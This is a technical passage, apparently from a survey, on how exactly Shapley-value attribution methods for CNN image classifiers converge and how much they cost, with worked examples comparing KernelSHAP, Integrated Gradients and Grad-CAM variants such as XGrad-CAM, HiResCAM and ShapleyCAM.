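We can check this on the three-location game, where A alone yields 2, A and B together yield 6, and C adds nothing. With three players, every coalition in the sum has the same weight, 1/6. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the credits. Once we use the constraint $a+b+c=6$ to simplify the six squared errors, their sum is

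$$(a-2)^2+(a-6)^2+b^2+(b-4)^2+2c^2.$$

This is smallest at $a=4$, $b=2$ and $c=0$, which are the Shapley values, even though the fit is poor. The credits predict 4 for A alone, where the true value is 2, and the squared errors add up to 16. No additive rule can exactly fit a game in which two players earn something only together.

The full regression requires the value of every coalition. KernelSHAP instead draws coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to $w$, and solves the regression using only those. As the sample grows to include every coalition, the solution approaches the Shapley values.

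The kernel favours very small and very large coalitions. For a 7 by 7 feature map with 49 players, about 23% of the draws contain just one location or all but one. These coalitions matter most for the Shapley formula, but Musco and Witter describe the exact choice of probabilities as heuristic. In practice, it helps considerably to evaluate the complement of each coalition drawn, so that every player is present in half of the sample, and to avoid drawing the same coalition twice.

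Hamilton and colleagues extended the kernel idea from single players to pairs because their search-engine explanations need to show which part of one image matches which part of another. They estimate Shapley-Taylor indices, which assign credit to pairs as well as to individuals. Their kernel estimates all the pairs in one regression, whereas the older sampling scheme estimated each pair separately.

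They compared the two on randomly initialised three-layer networks with 15 inputs, which have only 32,768 coalitions, few enough to compute the true indices. This kind of comparison is possible only because both schemes converge to the same values. The kernel often needed about a tenth of the network evaluations to reach the same mean squared error. Results on random functions of 15 binary variables were similar. Because the networks were tiny and untrained, the experiment doesn't show how many evaluations an image classifier needs.

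### Integrated Gradients

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP treat each player as either present or absent. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also uses the states in between. It moves from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ in a straight line and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

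Integrated Gradients moves every feature from its value in the baseline $x'$ at $t=0$ to its value in the input $x$ at $t=1$. For each small increase in $t$, the change in the output is the sum of the features' contributions. The method adds up each feature's contributions along the path. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the resulting totals sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, as efficiency requires.

In practice, software evaluates the gradient at $k$ points on the line and averages the results. One backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, so the number of passes depends on $k$ but not on the number of features. The features can be pixels or, as in Hamilton and colleagues' replacement for Grad-CAM, locations in a feature map.

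As $k$ grows, the credits converge to the Aumann-Shapley value, the analogue of the Shapley value for players that can be partly present. Both values assign credit along paths from the baseline to the input. The Aumann-Shapley value uses only the straight line, along which all the features move together. The Shapley value averages over all the paths that move one feature at a time, and each order in permutation sampling is one of these paths.

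### Different limits for the same function

Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2^2$, with the input at $(1,1)$ and the baseline at $(0,0)$. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the credits should add up to 1.

Neither feature produces anything alone, because $f(1,0)=f(0,1)=0$. Whichever feature joins second therefore gets the full credit of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of $(1/2,1/2)$.

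To get the Aumann-Shapley value, we integrate the gradients along the line $x_1=x_2=t$ from $t=0$ to $t=1$. The gradients are $x_2^2=t^2$ for the first feature and $2x_1x_2=2t^2$ for the second, so the value is $(1/3,2/3)$.

The two values differ because the Shapley value uses only the four corners of the square, where each feature is 0 or 1. At these corners $x_2^2$ equals $x_2$, so the exponent has no effect. The Aumann-Shapley value also uses points inside the square, where the output is more sensitive to a small relative change in $x_2$ than in $x_1$.

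The table compares these exact values with several approximations. The midpoint rule divides the path into equal steps and evaluates the gradient at the middle of each. For Grad-CAM, we treat the two features as the activations of one channel at two locations.

| Procedure | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Aumann-Shapley value | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
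| One gradient at the endpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, two midpoint steps | 0.3125 | 0.625 | 0.9375 |
| Integrated Gradients, four midpoint steps | 0.328 | 0.656 | 0.984 |
| Grad-CAM before ReLU | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A single gradient at the endpoint gives both credits as three times their Aumann-Shapley values. The credit for $x_1$ is about 0.021 too low with two steps and about 0.005 too low with four. Each doubling of the number of steps divides the error by four.

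None of this brings us closer to the Shapley value. Even with a million steps, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a credit of 1/3, which is 1/6 below its Shapley value. We therefore have to name the value a method converges to when we say that it converges.

After normalisation, Grad-CAM's credits are in the same proportion as the Shapley values, but only because a one-channel map has the same proportions as the activations, which happen to be equal here.

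Schut and colleagues measured the difference on images between the two limits, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. Their method, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, puts the features in a random order, divides them into groups, and moves one group at a time from baseline to input, applying Integrated Gradients within each group. The result is the Shapley value with a fixed baseline if every group contains a single feature, and ordinary Integrated Gradients if one group contains all the features. The sampled version, MMBS, draws both the orders and the points on the path at random.

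MMBS was tested on a small CNN trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing. For each of 40 images, permutation sampling averaged over 10,000 orders gave a reference estimate of the Shapley values. The error of each MMBS estimate was its squared distance from the reference, divided by the squared size of the reference, so a blank map scores 1.

When the pixels were split into eight or more groups, so that at most 98 moved together, the error of MMBS came very close to 0 after 10,000 iterations. With a single group, MMBS is a sampled form of Integrated Gradients, and its error never fell below 1.1. Integrated Gradients was therefore a worse estimate of the Shapley values than a blank map. This doesn't count against it as an estimate of the Aumann-Shapley value, but it shows that the two values aren't interchangeable on a trained network.

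### Is Integrated Gradients unique?

Shapley's theorem identifies a single rule for dividing the value of a discrete game, in which each player is either present or absent. Integrated Gradients also uses gradients at points between these extremes, so it needs its own uniqueness theorem. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the method, relies on results from the economics of cost sharing, the study of how users of a common service should divide its cost.

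In 2022, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn challenged this argument. Cost-sharing theorems typically concern functions that never decrease, since more demand doesn't make a service cheaper overall. A neural network's score can fall when an input rises, so the theorems may not apply. They repaired the argument by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature receive negative credit if moving the features from their baseline values to their actual values never lowers the output.

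The axiom excludes some rules that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. For $f=x_1x_2$, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, one such path raises $x_1$ to 2, then raises $x_2$ to 1, and finally lowers $x_1$ back to 1. This gives $x_1$ a credit of −1 and $x_2$ a credit of 2. The total is correct, and the rule satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom, but $x_1$ gets negative credit even though raising it never lowers the output.

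According to Fanale's summary of the repaired theorem, efficiency, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity together characterise a family of methods that average over paths along which no feature reverses direction. Integrated Gradients, which uses a straight line, and the Shapley value, which uses paths that change one feature at a time, both belong to this family. Symmetry doesn't distinguish them either, since Schut and colleagues prove that both satisfy the same eight axioms, including symmetry and these four.

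Stronger axioms can separate Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value. In 2025, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published four sets of axioms that each single out Integrated Gradients. Schut and colleagues deduce that the Shapley value with a fixed baseline must violate two axioms from those sets, proportionality and symmetric monotonicity. Proportionality requires, roughly, that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, the credits are proportional to the features' values. For $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives credits of 18 and 9, which have the same 2:1 ratio as the features, while the Shapley values are 17 and 10.

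Other axioms, such as demand monotonicity from cost sharing, favour the Shapley value. Demand monotonicity requires that users who demand more never pay less as a result. The cost-sharing version of the Shapley value satisfies this axiom, but the Aumann-Shapley method doesn't. Schut and colleagues leave open whether the theorems that single out the Shapley value on this basis extend to neural networks.

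There is therefore no single fair assignment of credit that every sensible method must approach. This weakens the claim that the axioms determine which method to use, but not the argument for convergence. We can measure error against either value if we also state which output we are explaining, what the players are, and what the baseline is.

### How to check an estimate

Efficiency gives us a simple test for Integrated Gradients, in which we add up the credits and compare the sum with $f(x)-f(x')$. A large gap means we need more steps. In the example above, the gap was 0.0625 with two midpoint steps and 0.0156 with four.

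Credits can be wrong even when their sum is close to the correct total, because their errors can cancel. For $f=x_1^3-x_2^3$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the correct credits are 1 and −1, but a single gradient at the endpoint gives 3 and −3. Both pairs add up to the correct total of zero, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the error. It is safer to also double the number of steps and check whether the individual credits change.

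How quickly the error falls depends on the network. The fourfold improvement in our example relies on the function being smooth. In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant over stretches of the path and jumps between them. Each jump can cause an error proportional to $1/k$, so doubling the number of steps may only halve the error.

KernelSHAP needs a different convergence test, because its regression forces the credits to add up to the correct total. The gap between their sum and that total is zero whether we draw fifty coalitions or fifty thousand. It is also zero for permutation sampling, even after one ordering.

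Hamilton and colleagues report how far each method's credits are from the required total. On one set of image pairs, Integrated Gradients on feature maps missed the total by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, depending on the network, while a KernelSHAP-type estimate on the same maps missed by 0.00. The KernelSHAP-type estimate is constrained to match the total, so the zero doesn't show that its credits were more accurate.

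We have to measure the variance of sampled estimates. With permutation sampling, we can store each player's contribution in every sampled order, compute the standard deviation, and divide by $\sqrt{M}$. With KernelSHAP, we can repeat the calculation with fresh random draws and compare the results. If two independent runs have the same size, half the average squared difference between them estimates the variance of one run. Repeated runs can't reveal an error they share, so we should also check that the credits remain stable as the sample grows.

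Schut and colleagues checked their Fashion MNIST reference against a second, independent run of 10,000 orders and found a relative error close to zero. They couldn't do the same for ImageNet, because permutation sampling over individual colour values takes too long. Instead, they used references of only 30 or 100 orders, or a long run of their own method, MMBS. MMBS seemed to converge in a similar way on ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker because short references are noisy and comparing MMBS with a longer run of itself can't reveal a flaw in the method.

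### How much computation it takes

The usual objection to Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. A 7 by 7 feature map has $2^{49}$ coalitions, or about $5.6\times10^{14}$. Evaluating all of them would take about 18,000 years at a millisecond each.

If the head is linear, computing exact Shapley values takes one backward pass. For other heads, published experiments use a few hundred to a few thousand evaluations. Hamilton and colleagues allowed KernelSHAP 5,000 evaluations for about 50 image segments. Integrated Gradients on feature maps needed on the order of 100 evaluations. Musco and Witter compare estimators at five evaluations per player, which would be 245 for a 7 by 7 map.

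With 49 locations, permutation sampling can run through about 100 orders in 5,000 evaluations, so the standard error of each credit is about a tenth of its standard deviation across orders. This is accurate enough to find the main regions of a heatmap, though perhaps not to rank two locations with similar credits.

When the players are locations in a feature map, each evaluation takes little compute, because the convolutional layers below the map run once and only the head runs again for each coalition. Image segments take more compute, since every new combination of segments requires a full pass through the network.

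Working with individual pixels takes far more computation still. Schut and colleagues timed permutation sampling on ResNet-50, with each of the three colour values of each pixel as a player. A single order took 696 seconds on one graphics processor, so 10,000 orders would take about 80 days for one image. On a vision transformer with larger images, a single order took 1 hour and 41 minutes.

Their own method reduces this computing time by moving many pixels together. With eight groups, one iteration on ResNet-50 took 0.23 seconds, about 3,000 times less than one order of permutation sampling. They used 1,024 iterations per image in their comparisons with other methods, or about four minutes. That is practical for auditing selected images but not for explaining every prediction of a busy system.

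The objection that Shapley values take too much computation is strongest against pixel-level values and in uses where speed matters more than accuracy. It is weak against Shapley-type values for the final feature map, where people usually apply Grad-CAM.

### Error bounds for a limited budget

A proof of convergence shows what happens as the sample grows without limit, but not how accurate an estimate from 500 evaluations is. When Musco and Witter first submitted their paper, KernelSHAP was widely used, but no bound existed on its error for a finite sample.

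Leverage SHAP, Musco and Witter's modified version of KernelSHAP, changes how likely each coalition is to be drawn. It uses leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the solution. Computing these scores would normally require processing all $2^n-2$ rows, which sampling is meant to avoid, but Musco and Witter prove that the score of a coalition $S$ is proportional to $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. The method can therefore pick a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. With 49 players, about 4% of the drawn coalitions contain one location or all but one, compared with 23% for KernelSHAP.

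For a fixed probability of failure, they prove that a number of evaluations proportional to

$$n\log n+\frac{n}{\epsilon}$$

is enough to bring the weighted squared error of the regression within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of its minimum. The minimum occurs at the true Shapley values. Doubling the number of players thus slightly more than doubles the cost, whereas it squares the number of coalitions.

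The bound applies directly to how well the credits fit the coalitions and only indirectly to the credits themselves. In the three-location game, the minimum weighted error is 16/6. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the squared errors of the three credits can add up to at most 0.8, which still allows one credit to be off by more than half a point. The guarantee is strongest when players interact least. If the game is additive, the minimum is zero, so the credits must be exact.

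Musco and Witter also explain why we can't expect a guarantee that each credit is within, say, 10% of its true value. Estimating Shapley values to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for all games unless P ≠ NP, a central conjecture of computer science, is false. Very small credits may get the wrong sign even when the total error is low.

In experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software library. The advantage was largest when the sample was small relative to the number of players, or when the value of each coalition was noisy. Such noise is common if the baseline is a random sample from other images. Later, Chen and colleagues proved bounds for KernelSHAP too.

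A bound on an attribution method's error is only as useful as the value the method converges to. Fanale's GRALIS averages over coalitions as the Shapley value does, but replaces each marginal contribution with an Integrated Gradients term in which the new player and all earlier players move from baseline to input together. Fanale proves that with $m$ random orders and $k$ integration steps, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ plus $1/k^2$. The $1/k^2$ rate requires a smoother function than a ReLU network computes.

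This bound measures the distance to GRALIS's limit, which is neither the Shapley value nor the Aumann-Shapley value. For $f=x_1x_2^2$ with uniform weights, the limit is $(1/6,1/3)$, so the credits add up to 1/2 instead of 1. In a three-feature example from Fanale, the output is 11 but the credits add up to 8.5. When the joint effect of $d$ features is a simple product, GRALIS assigns only $1/d$ of it. Fanale accepts this loss in exchange for a path that captures how features act together.

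GRALIS also gives more weight to coalitions near the baseline, which can move the total further from the output. On breast-tissue images, its credits missed the required total by about 0.40 on average. Fanale divides this gap into error from sampling and integration, which more computation would remove, and error built into the method. No one has yet measured how much each contributes to the 0.40.

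## The case for correcting Grad-CAM at little extra cost

Grad-CAM introduces two errors by averaging gradients over locations and treating a curved head as linear. Several researchers argue that we can shrink or remove these errors without the hundreds or thousands of network evaluations that a full Shapley estimate takes. Removing the averaging error takes no extra computation, because Grad-CAM already computes the gradient at every location before averaging. Correcting for curvature takes more work, because a single gradient doesn't capture it.

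The corrections address different errors and use different players. As before, $A^k_j$ is the activation of channel $k$ at location $j$, and $g^k_j$ is the gradient of the score with respect to it. All credits are values before ReLU and normalisation.

### XGrad-CAM: the right total for each channel

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) kept one weight per channel and looked for the weights that come closest to satisfying two axioms. Their "conservation" axiom requires the map's values to add up to the class score, which is efficiency with a baseline output of zero. Their "sensitivity" axiom requires that, if we set a whole channel to zero, the score falls by exactly the amount that channel adds to the map.

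Fu and colleagues add up the violations of both axioms and look for the weights that minimise the sum. They consider networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, such a head is a linear function plus a constant, so we can write the score as

$$y=\sum_k\sum_j g^k_jA^k_j+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the effects of the biases in the later layers. If we ignore $\varepsilon$ and a similar term for interactions between channels, the solution is

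$$\alpha_k=\sum_j\frac{A^k_j}{\sum_iA^k_i}\,g^k_j.$$

This is still an average of the gradients, but more active locations count for more. In our example with activations 4 and 2 and weights 3 and 0, the average is $\tfrac46\cdot3+\tfrac26\cdot0=2$. XGrad-CAM therefore gives credits of 8 and 4, compared with 6 and 3 for Grad-CAM. The new credits add up to the score of 12, which restores efficiency, but the credit of the right location, a dummy, rises from 3 to 4.

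XGrad-CAM can also violate symmetry and assign the wrong sign. With weights 1 and 2, both locations contribute 4, but XGrad-CAM gives them 5.33 and 2.67. With weights 3 and −1, it gives the right location a credit of 3.33, even though that location lowers the score.

In these one-channel examples, XGrad-CAM only rescales Grad-CAM's map, and normalisation undoes the change. Multiplying 6 and 3 by 12/9 gives the same 8 and 4. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) criticises satisfying the axiom by rescaling afterwards, because the rescaling is unrelated to how the method assigned the credit.

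With hundreds of channels, XGrad-CAM changes how much each channel counts relative to the others, as well as the map's overall scale. If the head is linear, each channel's total in the map is exactly its Shapley value in a game whose players are the channels, so XGrad-CAM divides credit correctly between channels. Within each channel, however, it still spreads credit in proportion to activation, whether or not the head uses the location.

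For nonlinear heads, the two axioms can contradict each other. Suppose two channels each have an activation of 1 at a single location, and the score is their product. Removing either channel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so sensitivity requires a credit of 1 for each, while conservation requires a total of 1. Fu and colleagues therefore aim to satisfy the axioms only "as much as possible". They measured the terms they ignore on 1,000 images in five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101. These terms were small on average in the last spatial layer but large in shallow layers, so XGrad-CAM is better justified in the last spatial layer, where people usually apply it.

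Like Grad-CAM, the corrected method takes one forward and one backward pass. But its formula divides by the sum of the activations, so at layers that can output negative values, the sum can be close to zero and the channel's weight can become very large. For example, with activations of 4 and −3.9 and gradients of 3 and 0, the weight is 120 and the credits are 480 and −468, though they still add up to 12.

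### HiResCAM: a gradient for every location

Draelos and Carin drop the averaging altogether. Their method, HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping), multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds up the products over the channels:

$$L_j=\sum_kg^k_jA^k_j.$$

The players in the Shapley calculation are the locations of the feature map. HiResCAM's map has the same coarse grid as Grad-CAM's, despite its name. In the example, HiResCAM gives 12 and 0, which are the exact Shapley values.

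Draelos and Carin prove a guarantee for HiResCAM in networks where a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the gradient with respect to $A^k_j$ is the weight $w^k_j$, whatever the activations are. HiResCAM's value at location $j$ is therefore $\sum_k w^k_jA^k_j$, which equals the Shapley credit $c_j$ from the earlier analysis of a linear head, so all four axioms hold. The final ReLU breaks efficiency and linearity, as it does for Grad-CAM, but the locations that stay highlighted are exactly those that raised the score.

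HiResCAM needs no more computation than Grad-CAM, and in these networks it can need less. The gradients are the model's weights, so software can look them up during the forward pass and skip the backward pass. Draelos and Carin suggest that this makes the maps practical to use during training.

The guarantee improves on Grad-CAM only for networks with one fully connected layer directly on top of unpooled feature maps, and few standard classifiers have this design. If a network pools its feature maps before one linear layer, the two methods already agree. The proof doesn't apply to networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing one of the two designs with a single final layer, either with or without pooling. This reverses the original aim of Grad-CAM, which was to explain any CNN without changing its architecture.

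HiResCAM can still help in a pooled network when applied to a slightly earlier layer. In the earlier example, where the last convolution outputs 4 and −2, Grad-CAM gives −3 and 1.5 there, while HiResCAM gives the correct values, −6 and 0.

### Where the guarantee lapses

If the head has more than one layer, its gradients depend on the activations and the proof no longer applies. For the saturated score $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, both Shapley values are 0.5, but both gradients are zero. HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM therefore return a blank map, as Grad-CAM did for the capped score earlier.

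A small ReLU network can compute this function, since $\min(1,s)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-s)$. In the equation that Fu and colleagues use, the products of gradient and activation add up to zero, so the bias term $\varepsilon$, which they leave out, equals the whole score.

The credit can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the only location has activation $a=4$ and the score is $|a-3|$, which two ReLU units can compute. The score is 1, but it would be 3 if the location were absent ($a=0$), so the location's contribution is −2. The gradient at $a=4$ is 1, so HiResCAM gives the location a credit of $1 \times 4 = 4$.

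With any head, HiResCAM gives zero credit to a location that the head ignores completely, because the gradient there is zero in every channel. Grad-CAM tends to spread credit to such locations, and HiResCAM avoids this even in a network like VGG-16. It can still miss locations that the head does use, or give them credit of the wrong size or sign.

HiResCAM's total is also exact for nonlinear heads that are nonnegatively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the inputs by any $t\geq0$ multiplies the output by $t$. A ReLU network without biases is an example. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that for such functions, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient times input. This is because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input, so its average over the line equals its value at the input.

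For a head without biases, HiResCAM therefore gives the Aumann-Shapley value, which can differ from the Shapley value. For example, for the score $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(2,1)$, HiResCAM gives 2 and −1, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. Both pairs add up to the score of 1.

Most trained heads have biases. Fu and colleagues measured a small $\varepsilon$ in the last layer, which suggests that HiResCAM's total is often close to the score there. We can't infer from this whether the individual credits are close to either value.

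### Integrated Gradients on the feature map

To deal with curvature, we can evaluate the gradient at more than one point. Hamilton and colleagues recommend applying Integrated Gradients to the feature map instead of the pixels. With zero activations as the baseline, the credit of location $j$ is

$$L_j=\sum_kA^k_j\int_0^1g^k_j(tA)\,dt,$$

where $g^k_j(tA)$ is the gradient when all activations have a fraction $t$ of their actual values. HiResCAM is the special case in which we evaluate the gradient only at $t=1$.

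In the saturated example, the score at fraction $t$ is $\min(1,2t)$. Each gradient is 1 until $t=0.5$ and 0 afterwards, so its average is 0.5 and both credits are 0.5. In the example with $|a-3|$, the gradient is −1 for the first three quarters of the path and 1 for the last quarter. The average is −0.5, and multiplying it by the activation of 4 gives the correct contribution of −2.

As with pixels, the credits converge to the Aumann-Shapley value. The method also avoids Grad-CAM's averaging error because it uses each location's own gradient. This is why Hamilton and colleagues found no credit in the masked half of their search engine's picture.

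Each step requires another forward and backward pass, but only through the head. In a network like ResNet-50, the head is just pooling and one linear layer, so a step takes almost no time. However, the raw score is then linear, so one step is already exact. The extra steps matter for heads like VGG-16's, or when we explain an earlier layer or a probability.

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021), which combines Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients, gives a rough idea of how much computation path methods need. On ResNet-50, the combined method took 54.8 milliseconds per image with 20 steps, compared with 11.3 milliseconds for Grad-CAM. Using more steps made it slower without noticeably changing the maps. The roughly fivefold increase over Grad-CAM is small for someone inspecting a few hundred images.

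### Expected Grad-CAM and minimal infidelity

Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. If a feature equals its baseline value, its attribution is zero, however much the model depends on it. For instance, if the baseline is a black image, the pixels of a black cat get zero attribution.

Expected Gradients reduces this problem by drawing many baselines from real data and averaging the results. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, brought this idea to CAM methods. Their method samples images from a reference dataset, picks a random point between each of them and the image under explanation, and adds smoothing noise. It then uses gradients from these points to compute the channel weights. In outline,

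$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_j\Phi^k_j,$$

where $\Phi^k_j$ is the smoothed average of the path gradients at location $j$ and $Z$ is the number of locations. Every sample requires a pass through the whole network, because the baselines are images.

The theoretical argument for the method relies on infidelity, a measure from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). Infidelity describes how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input. Let $I$ be a random perturbation that we subtract from the input $x$, and let $\Phi$ be a list of credits per unit of change, one for each feature. Then

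$$\text{infidelity}(\Phi)=\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The product $I^\top\Phi$ is the drop in output that the explanation predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Minimising the average squared difference is an ordinary regression problem. Its solution satisfies

$$\mathbb E[II^\top]\,\Phi=\mathbb E\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big].$$

In *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) derive channel weights that minimise infidelity and report a theorem that completeness is "both a necessary and sufficient axiom" for this optimum. They conclude that CAM variants based on SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, violate completeness and are therefore provably suboptimal.

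The 2024 preprint sets out two conditions for this argument. The first is that the matrix $\mathbb E[II^\top]$ must be invertible, which requires the perturbations to vary in every direction. The second is completeness, which means that $I^\top\Phi=f(x)-f(x-I)$ for the perturbation $I$. The infidelity is the average squared difference between the two sides of this equation, so it is zero if and only if the equation holds for practically all the perturbations we might draw.

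This condition is much stronger than efficiency, because a single list of credits has to predict the effect of every perturbation, not just the total effect of removing everything. For a linear head, the weights do this. For a nonlinear head, there may be no such list, in which case efficiency no longer ensures low infidelity.

The product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ shows how. Suppose we remove $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, with equal probability. The score drops from 1 to 0 in all three cases, so completeness would require $\Phi_1=1$, $\Phi_2=1$ and $\Phi_1+\Phi_2=1$. No credits satisfy all three equations. Credits of 2/3 and 2/3 give the lowest infidelity, 1/9, but they add up to 4/3, while efficiency requires 1. Among credits that add up to 1, the Shapley values, 1/2 and 1/2, have the lowest infidelity, 1/6.

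Which explanation has the lowest infidelity also depends on the perturbations we choose. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* shows that the plain gradient is optimal in the limit of very small perturbations, occlusion is optimal when we remove one feature at a time, and the Shapley value is optimal for another choice. A proof that a method minimizes infidelity therefore supports the method only to the extent that we care about the perturbations used in the proof. Buono and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that baselines from real data produce fewer unnatural images than a constant baseline.

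*Soft Local Completeness* argues that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality explanation. This is compatible with the earlier claim, though the two look opposed, because the paper's objection concerns a single total. Even a poor explanation can match that total after rescaling, whereas matching the effect of every perturbation would be a demanding test.

In the 2024 formula, the heatmap can also differ from the optimal $\Phi$ because the method averages $\Phi$ over locations to get one weight per channel. If the model gives the left location a weight of 3 and the right a weight of 0, $\Phi=(3,0)$ has zero infidelity. But multiplying the activations 4 and 2 by any single channel weight gives the right location half as much credit as the left, when the right should get none. Better gradients correct for saturation, but the dummy axiom can still fail as long as the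 last step averages them.

### ShapleyCAM: adding the second derivative

Cai's ShapleyCAM accounts for curvature by using both the gradient and the second derivatives at the full feature map, rather than evaluating the gradient at several points. The second derivatives describe how the gradient changes nearby. The players are again the locations.

Let $X$ be the vector of all activations, and let $X_j$ be the same vector with everything except location $j$ set to zero. For a coalition $S$, $X_S$ keeps only the locations in $S$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output at $X$, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Cai approximates the output by its second-order Taylor expansion around $X$:

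$$v(S)\approx v(N)+g^\top(X_S-X)+\tfrac12(X_S-X)^\top H(X_S-X).$$

Under this approximation, adding location $j$ to $S$ changes the output by

$$g^\top X_j+\tfrac12X_j^\top HX_j-X^\top HX_j+X_S^\top HX_j.$$

Only the last term depends on who is already present. In a random order, every other location comes before $j$ half the time, so the average of $X_S$ is $\tfrac12(X-X_j)$. Substituting this average cancels the term $\tfrac12X_j^\top HX_j$ and leaves

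$$\phi_j=g^\top X_j-\tfrac12X^\top HX_j.$$

The formula subtracts a curvature correction from HiResCAM's credit. It gives exact Shapley values for any function whose third and higher derivatives are zero. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, HiResCAM gives each location a credit of 1, so the total is twice what it should be. The correction subtracts 0.5 from each, leaving 0.5 and 0.5.

For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, the gradient is $(1,2)$ and $X^\top H$ is $(2,4)$. Subtracting half of $X^\top H$ from the gradient leaves zero, so both credits are zero, although the Shapley values are both 0.5. For $x_1^2x_2^2$, the correction is too large and both credits are −1, so two locations that produce the score together both appear to lower it. A third-order formula would handle the cubic function but could fail on the quartic one. ShapleyCAM is meant to approximate the Shapley value, but it has no setting we can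 increase to get closer to it, so it isn't convergent in the sense that sampling and integration are.

Second derivatives don't help with saturation either. At $(1,1)$, the function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ is flat, so its gradient and Hessian are both zero. A head built from linear layers and ReLU has a Hessian of zero almost everywhere, so for its raw score the corrected formula is the same as HiResCAM's.

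The Hessian matters in Cai's experiments because Cai explains a different output, which combines the raw score $y^c$ with the logarithm of the class probability $p_c$:

$$U=y^c+\ln p_c.$$

The probability term brings in the competing classes, while the raw score keeps the gradient from vanishing when the network is almost certain. In a network with pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM is already exact for the raw score. The second-order term improves the map there only if we use the combined output, which is curved because of the softmax inside $p_c$.

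Cai defines several versions of the method. ShapleyCAM-H applies the formula at every location and so keeps the Shapley property, apart from the expansion's error. The default version, ShapleyCAM, computes the same corrected weights but averages them over each channel, as Grad-CAM does with gradients. Cai justifies this with the same argument as for Grad-CAM's averaging. On a linear head, the Hessian is zero, so the default version gives the same 6 and 3 as Grad-CAM and breaks the same axioms. The averaging is harmless only if the network pools the explained layer directly, because every location in a channel then has the same corrected weight.

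The table compares the methods on four small heads, each with one channel and two locations. The last three columns use activations of $(1,1)$. The final row uses only two gradients, taken at 25% and 75% of the full activations.

| Method | Weights 3, 0 at (4, 2) | $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_2^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 12, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Aumann-Shapley value | 12, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.333, 0.667 |
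| Grad-CAM | 6, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 8, 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | 12, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| ShapleyCAM | 6, 3 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| ShapleyCAM-H | 12, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, two steps | 12, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.313, 0.625 |

ShapleyCAM needs one more backward pass than Grad-CAM. The full Hessian would have about ten billion entries for ResNet-50's last feature map, but the formula needs only the product $X^\top H$, which standard software can compute without storing the matrix. On the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Cai reports that ResNet-50 took 40 minutes with ShapleyCAM and 30 minutes with Grad-CAM. Score-CAM, which runs the network once for every channel instead of using gradients, took more than 32 hours.

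Two steps of Integrated Gradients also take two backward passes. On these four functions, they come at least as close to the Aumann-Shapley value as ShapleyCAM-H comes to the Shapley value, and we can add steps if two aren't enough. This weakens the case for second derivatives as the way to account for curvature with little extra computation, though we can't tell from four toy functions which method is better on trained networks.

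### Channels as players: LIFT-CAM

Some methods compute Shapley-type values for whole channels instead of locations. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh treat each channel's feature map as one player and use its Shapley value as the channel's weight. LIFT-CAM, their method, estimates these values in one backward pass using DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with a reference value and passes the differences back through the network. Jung and Oh prove that, for a linear head, the result is proportional to the channels' exact Shapley values.

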